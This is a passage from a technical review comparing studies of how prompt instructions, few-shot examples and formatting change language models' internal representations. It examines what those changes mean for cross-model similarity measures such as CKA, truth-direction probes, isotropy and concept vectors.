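*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou et al., 2025) compares demonstrations with instructions, using sentences labeled by sentiment, topic and intent, with five categories each. Base models received each sentence alone, after an instruction, or after labeled examples. All three prompts ended with "Category:", so the last token was the same. This avoids one of the problems in the fourteen-model check, where the formats may have ended differently.

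They measured how well the categories separate, using a score called manifold capacity. It is higher when a simple linear classifier can tell the categories apart more easily. The effect of the prompt depended on which hidden states they used:

| Prompt | Average over the sentence's own tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | little change from the sentence alone | better separation, from about layer 8 onward |
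| Worked examples | better separation in early and middle layers | better separation than with an instruction |

Whether the examples had correct labels, shuffled labels or arbitrary letters made little difference when representations were averaged over the sentence's tokens. Seeing similar sentences seems to matter more for this average than learning the task. Examples of one task, such as sorting by topic, also improved the separation of categories for another, such as sentiment, though by less. At the last token, in the late layers, more examples of one task instead made the categories of the others harder to separate.

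Accuracy did not reliably reflect these changes. With five examples, it varied from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples the researchers chose, but the separation at the last token hardly changed. Even when accuracy was lowest, the separation was better than with an instruction. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the model had separated the categories but failed to convert them into the right words. Changing the examples could therefore affect a benchmark score a lot and representational similarity only a little. This remains uncertain, because categories can stay equally separable while the representations of inputs within them shift relative to one another.

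In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) found an even larger effect on 9,181 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They clustered the last-token states and compared the clusters with the subjects, using an index that is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. In Llama-3-8B, five worked examples raised the best match at any layer from below 0.27 to 0.82, with the peak in the early layers.

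However, the examples came from a set with only five questions per subject. If each question followed examples from its own subject, as is usual for MMLU, all questions on a subject followed the same five examples. The last token's states also depend on those examples, so they could cluster by subject even if the question had no effect on them. The result may reflect the shared examples as much as a better grasp of the subjects.

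In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the path that hidden states take from one token to the next within a prompt. The path is straight when the steps between successive states point in similar directions. Earlier work had linked straighter paths to text that is easier to predict. The researchers split each worked example into the question ("Q: Latvia"), the fixed layout that follows ("A:" on a new line) and the answer ("Riga"), and measured how straight the path was in each part in Gemma-2-27B.

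Worked examples affect different parts of the prompt differently. On the country-to-capital task, adding examples made the path through the layout tokens steadily straighter. The path through the question became less straight after the first example and then stayed about the same, while the path through the answer didn't change significantly. On riddles with a list of options, eight examples made the path through the options straighter and the path through the answer less straight.

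This matters for similarity studies because the last token of a few-shot prompt is usually part of the layout, like the colon in "A:" here. But the straightness of a path within one prompt doesn't show how different inputs are arranged, so we can't use the result to predict whether CKA will rise or fall. The result also comes from a single model.

### Predictions for two models

The fourteen-model check included a prompt with three worked examples, but Usama and Chang didn't report its CKA scores separately. The following predictions about cross-model similarity are therefore untested inferences from experiments within single models.

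If the score uses representations averaged over the input's own tokens, switching from zero-shot to few-shot prompts should change it more than adding an instruction does. If the examples make both models separate the same categories, CKA between the models should rise. If only one model receives examples, only its representations change, and CKA is likely to be lower than when both models receive them.

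Clear examples could make two models' representations at the last token more similar, just as a specific instruction might. Ambiguous examples could make them less similar. One model might treat "Hwasong-6: North Korea" as a product and its producer, and the other as a product and its country, and they would then represent the next products in different arrangements. Additional examples that rule out one interpretation should make the representations more similar again. An instruction that names the task makes this kind of mismatch less likely.

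Some evidence suggests that different models react to context in similar ways. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how context moves the representations of concepts in six model families. The movements in one model predicted those in the others significantly better than chance. However, beating chance is a weak standard, and the result concerns context in general, not the difference between zero-shot and few-shot prompts.

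Base models and their tuned versions may have more in common. Davidson and colleagues added instruction vectors from tuned models to the matching base models, and in three of them accuracy came close to that of the tuned version. In the Llama 3.2 base models, the vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that the two versions of a model largely share their lexical task heads, although the base version has fewer for most tasks.

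Few-shot prompts could also raise CKA without making two models process the inputs more alike. If the examples differ by subject or benchmark, any model will tend to group the inputs by subject or benchmark too. As with the image categories, CKA could then be high mainly because the models agree on the groups, even if they disagree about the inputs within each group. Using the same examples for all inputs, or computing CKA separately for each subject, would prevent this.

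## The same content in different layouts and templates

Instructions and worked examples add content to a prompt, so experiments that vary them can't isolate the effect of form. A few studies come closer by keeping the content the same and changing mainly how it is written. Their results seem to conflict. In one, hidden states from different formats hardly overlap, while in another, directions extracted under different formats are almost identical.

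### One circuit in fifteen notations

The strongest separation of content from presentation comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*. They generated random logic circuits with 5 or 6 inputs and 12 to 16 gates, and asked how many outputs would change if one input flipped. They wrote each problem in 15 formats, including plain English, Boolean formulas, nested lists and a matrix of connections. These formats change the presentation more than the layout, because they use different symbols. For Qwen3-32B, the average prompt had 253 tokens with Boolean formulas and 1,988 with a matrix.

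Accuracy ranged from 100% with Boolean formulas to 12.5% with a trace of the signals, a wider spread than most of those caused by separators and spacing. But two of the formats, a partial truth table and a list of constraints, may leave out information required for the task. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-chat both scored exactly 21.25% on these two, although GPT-5-chat did at least as well as Qwen on nearly all the others.

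The researchers averaged Qwen3-32B's hidden states over all tokens of each prompt and pooled the results. In the final layer, 96.8% of the variance was between formats and 3.2% was between problems in the same format. The between-format share was 97.8% at layer 0 and 95.0% at layer 32. The silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It was 0.93 in the final layer, so the nearest other format was typically about 14 times as far away as other problems in the same format. Neither measure fell below 0.82 at any of the five layers sampled.

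Yang and colleagues argue that a model with a general concept of a logic circuit would place equivalent problems close together, whatever the notation. The result at layer 0 is a reason to doubt this reading. The model has computed nothing at that layer, so the average reflects only which tokens the prompt contains. The formats use different tokens, so they separate there in any model. The share attributed to format also depends on the problems. Random circuits of similar size resemble each other closely, and a more varied set would lower that share without any change in the model.

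### What happens to the offset

The hidden state for problem i in format f can be written as a sum of four parts:

$$x_{if}=m+a_f+c_i+e_{if}$$

Here m is the overall average, a_f is the offset that format f adds to every problem, c_i is what distinguishes problem i in all formats, and e_if is what distinguishes it only in format f. The 96.8% is a_f's share.

If every input in a comparison has the same format, centering removes both m and a_f, however large they are. The CKA between two formats then depends on c and e. If e is zero, all formats arrange the problems identically and CKA is 1. If c is zero and the remaining parts are unrelated, CKA is at chance level. Both cases are compatible with a share of 96.8%, because the other 3.2% contains c and e together. Yang and colleagues attribute all of that 3.2% to logical content, but some of it could be the effect of a format on particular problems.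 Cheng and Kriegeskorte also found that a shift was the largest part of an instruction's effect, so a large offset is not surprising.

If an input set mixes formats, centering removes only m, and the offsets can dominate the score. In the toy example, a prompt stretches the verdict axis in model A and the film-or-book axis in model B, giving a CKA of 0.22. If each of the four reviews is written in two formats, and both models place the formats 16 apart along a third axis, CKA within either format is still 0.22. For all eight texts together, it is 4114/4178, or 0.98, because the separation between formats, which is the same in both models, outweighs the difference in how they represent the reviews.

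Neighbor overlap also rises, but by less. With 100 problems in 15 formats, the overlap expected by chance at k = 10 is 10/1,499, or about 0.007. When both models separate the formats, each prompt's ten nearest neighbors all share its format, and the overlap expected by chance rises to 10/99, or about 0.10.

### Four layouts of the same questions

*Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) provides a purer test of layout. It studies isotropy, meaning how evenly the variance of the hidden states is spread over all directions. In five models, isotropy at the last prompt token rose until a middle or late layer and then dropped sharply in the next one, a drop the paper calls an isotropy cliff. At the same point, questions with the same answer letter began to cluster.

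The researchers put multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks into four layouts. The first is a block with blank lines between its parts, and the second is the same block without the blank lines. The third is a running paragraph with slightly different wording, ending in "The answer is". The fourth uses capitals, double bars and semicolons. The table shows the change in log isotropy at the cliff for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

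| Model | Block | Compact block | Paragraph | Bars and capitals | All four layouts, with four worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.39 | −0.29 | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.44 to −0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.66 | −0.73 | −0.37 | −0.67 | −0.58 to −0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.33 | −0.56 | +0.06 | −0.20 | −0.42 to −0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.49 | −0.68 | −0.06 | −0.17 | −0.49 to −0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.18 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.23 to −0.19 |

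Coskun and colleagues conclude that the cliff appears at the same layer regardless of task, prompt or number of examples, but their results are less uniform. Without examples, the drop disappeared in three models with the paragraph layout, and in Qwen2.5-3B also with bars and capitals. On MMLU-Pro, the hardest of the four benchmarks, isotropy fell in only 3 of 60 combinations of model, layout and number of examples. The researchers also chose one pair of layers for each model, partly by inspecting curves averaged over all layouts, so a cliff that moved to a later layer under one layout would look like a missing cliff in the table.

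Removing blank lines increased the drop in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.33 to 0.56 and raised the model's accuracy from 84.2% to 87.8%.

The paragraph layout may behave differently because it labels the options "(A)" and "(B)". After "The answer is", a model may be about to write a bracket or the text of an option, in which case its hidden states would be less likely to cluster by letter. Worked examples show what should come next, which would explain why the layouts are much more alike with four examples.

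Coskun and colleagues computed CKA only between neighboring layers of the same model, so their results don't show how similar a model's representations are across layouts. But the results suggest how layout could change a cross-model score. Once the states in two models cluster by answer letter, much of the CKA between the models will reflect whether they choose the same letters. With the paragraph layout and no examples, Qwen3-8B had a clear cliff and Qwen2.5-3B had none, so CKA between these two models might be lower with that layout than with the block layout.

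### A thousand concepts in five formats

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) found far more agreement between formats. They studied 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, two language models wrote 1,000 stories about each concept, with matching settings and characters. The researchers averaged a model's hidden states over the tokens of each story, excluding the first 50, and then over all stories about a concept. The concept vector is the difference between the averages for the two opposites.

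They extracted these vectors from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in five formats. The story appeared alone, after a description of the two concepts, as a user's message, or as an assistant's reply to a short or a detailed request. The average cosine similarity between vectors from two formats ranged from about 0.90 to 0.98, depending on the model and the formats.

Scherbakov and colleagues call the vectors almost identical. A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of 11 degrees, and 0.90 to 26 degrees. Both angles are small in a space with thousands of dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. But they are larger than sampling noise would explain, since vectors from two separate halves of the stories, in the same format, were only about 6 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995).

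Differences in model weights also contribute to the lowest cosines. The researchers used base models for the story alone and for the story after a description, and instruction-tuned models for the three chat formats. The cosine of 0.90 compares a story alone with a reply to a detailed request, so both the format and the weights differ. Among the three chat formats, which share their weights, the typical agreement was 0.944 in Llama, 0.962 in Gemma and 0.965 in Qwen.

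Much of the remaining difference was common to all concepts. When the format changed, the concept vectors moved mostly along the same few directions. Ten directions accounted for 71% to 75% of the total movement, and would have accounted for less than 1% if each vector had moved in a random direction.

Format affected some concepts more than others, and many of the most affected were the same in all three models. Of the 5% of concepts most sensitive to format in each model (about 52), 25 were on all three lists, compared with less than one expected by chance. The shared 25 include verbosity, mentioning one's own training, and working backward from a goal. The most stable concepts include comforting versus tormenting and physical violence versus safety. How much a concept's vector varied between samples of stories was almost unrelated to its sensitivity to format, so noisy vectors don't explain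 these differences.

The researchers suggest that a chat format changes the register of the text, and that directions encoding register rotate as a result. This fits verbosity but not formality versus casualness, which is clearly a difference in register yet was among the six most stable pairs. The concepts sensitive to format seem to have more to do with how an assistant answers, which is also what a chat format concerns.

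This is the closest any of these studies comes to a cross-model result. If a format affects the same concepts in different models, part of its effect may be shared, in which case the similarity between the models would change less than the changes within each model suggest. But the lists compare only how far each concept moved, not in which direction.

### Truth directions and the word "Answer"

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports a much larger difference between formats. The paper uses linear probes trained to tell true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France," from false ones. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, called a truth direction. The tasks covered facts about cities, counting and arithmetic, and the main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

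One probe was trained on bare statements and others on statements with an instruction. In one format, "Is the following correct?" came before the statement and "Answer:" came after it. The truth directions from the instructed prompts aligned well with each other despite their different wordings, but poorly with the direction from bare statements. For simple facts, the instructed and bare directions were almost perpendicular. For counting and arithmetic, their similarity was higher in the last layers.

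Poulis and colleagues conclude that instructions change the geometry of truth directions, but one of their controls suggests that the token's position matters more than the instruction. The probe read the last token, which was the period in a bare statement and the colon after "Answer" in the instructed prompts. Replacing that colon with a period changed little. When they kept the question but left out "Answer:", the truth directions aligned closely with those from bare statements.

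| Text before the statement | Without "Answer:" | With "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | not reported |
| Random words, or "Read the following sentence." | not reported | low similarity to the baseline |
| "Is the following correct?" | high similarity to the baseline | lowest similarity to the baseline |

The question had some effect, since random words lowered the similarity less than the question did when "Answer:" was present in both cases. The missing control is a bare statement followed by "Answer:", which would show how much of the change comes from reading a token after the statement instead of the statement's last token.

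Low cosines between probes don't by themselves show that the underlying states differ much, because many directions can separate true statements from false ones about equally well. Poulis and colleagues therefore also applied the probes trained on bare statements to instructed prompts, and measured the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one. On simple facts, this chance fell sharply at some layers. The drop was consistently large on the counting tasks and smaller for the arithmetic probes. An offset can't explain these drops, because it would add the same amount to every score and leave their order unchanged.

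Instructions could also make the probes more general. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts when the statements came without instructions. With instructions, they ranked a true statement above a false one 96% of the time on average. In the two Gemma models, transfer improved most clearly from counting tasks to simple facts, so the effect of an instruction seems to vary by model family.

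### Relevant prompts and random words

If a prompt helps a model represent what a task requires, relevant prompts should improve probes more than irrelevant ones. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, tested this with 26 templates. They wrote five each for detecting toxic comments, judging sentiment, sorting by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Five more consisted of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?", and the last contained only the text. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, released in 2018 and 2019 without instruction tuning.

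Templates relevant to the task had no consistent advantage. On toxicity and sentiment, probes of BERT's representations generally improved with any template, including random words, while probes of GPT-2's got worse. Relevant prompts sometimes lowered accuracy, and prompts for other tasks sometimes raised it.

To test the offset directly, the researchers also computed one vector for the template and another for the text, then averaged the two, so that the template shifted all texts equally. Probe accuracy on toxic comments stayed within 0.03 percentage points of its value without a template. The changes they found with real prompts must therefore come from how the template alters the states of individual texts. Leaving the template's own tokens out of the average gave similarly inconsistent results, so these tokens don't explain the pattern either.

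Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy suggest that their models may have had too little training to use prompts well. Averaging over tokens may also have contributed, since Kirsanov and colleagues found that instructions improved the separation of categories mainly at the last token.

Earlier work showed that very different prompts can lead to the same answers through different activations. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared prompts written by people with prompts found by an optimization algorithm, using two OPT models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The models completed facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. Some of the optimized prompts were meaningless strings of tokens, and others were sequences of vectors that don't correspond to any words.

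The larger model answered correctly 28.8% of the time with human prompts, 46.1% with meaningless strings and 58.0% with vector sequences. The researchers then measured how far two prompts activated the same units in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 for prompts of different types. Human prompts with more similar activations also agreed more often on the answer, but there was almost no such link between human and machine-made prompts.

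Kervadec and colleagues infer that the models process unnatural prompts through a distinct pathway. But their overlap score doesn't remove an offset shared by all inputs of a prompt type. If a prompt type activates the same extra units for every input, the overlap falls even if the representations of the inputs keep the same arrangement relative to each other.

### Why the results range so widely

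These studies measure different quantities, and a format can have a large effect on one quantity and none on another. The table shows this for the four reviews at the corners of a square. The verdict direction, like a concept vector, runs from the average unfavorable review to the average favorable one.

| What the second format does | Share of variance between formats | Cosine between verdict directions | CKA between formats |
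|---|---|---|---|
| Moves all reviews by 16 along a new axis | 97% | 1 | 1 |
| Stretches the verdict axis threefold | 0% | 1 | 0.78 |
| Turns the square by 90 degrees | 0% | 0 | 1 |

Yang and colleagues measured the first quantity and Scherbakov and colleagues the second. The circuit formats could be nearly separate and the concept vectors nearly identical in the same model, because subtracting one average from another cancels any offset they share, and that offset is nearly all of what Yang and colleagues measured. Neither result determines CKA, because unequal stretching can lower CKA even when the cosine is high, and a rotation can lower the cosine without changing CKA.

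Truth directions seem less stable than concept vectors partly because a probe depends on both the averages of the true and false statements and how widely the states spread in other directions. Its direction can therefore change even when the averages don't. Concept vectors also average over a thousand stories on each side, which removes much of the format's effect on individual texts.

The results also differ in the token positions they measure. After the first 50 tokens of a story, much of the context for each new token is the story, and an average over these later tokens gives little weight to the template. The last token of a prompt, by contrast, is often part of the template. At that position, Poulis and colleagues found nearly perpendicular truth directions, and small changes of layout altered the isotropy cliff.

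The effect of layer is less predictable. The circuit formats were about equally far apart at every layer, because their different tokens already separated them at the first layer. Truth directions for arithmetic agreed better across formats in late layers, whereas the effect of layout on isotropy appeared at one particular transition. A study of a single layer could therefore find agreement or disagreement, depending on which layer it uses.

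None of these results is a CKA between formats, although most of the studies had the hidden states needed to compute one. Comparing every pair of the 15 circuit formats would take 105 comparisons per layer and no new runs of the model. The comparisons would show how much of the remaining 3.2% of the variance the formats share.
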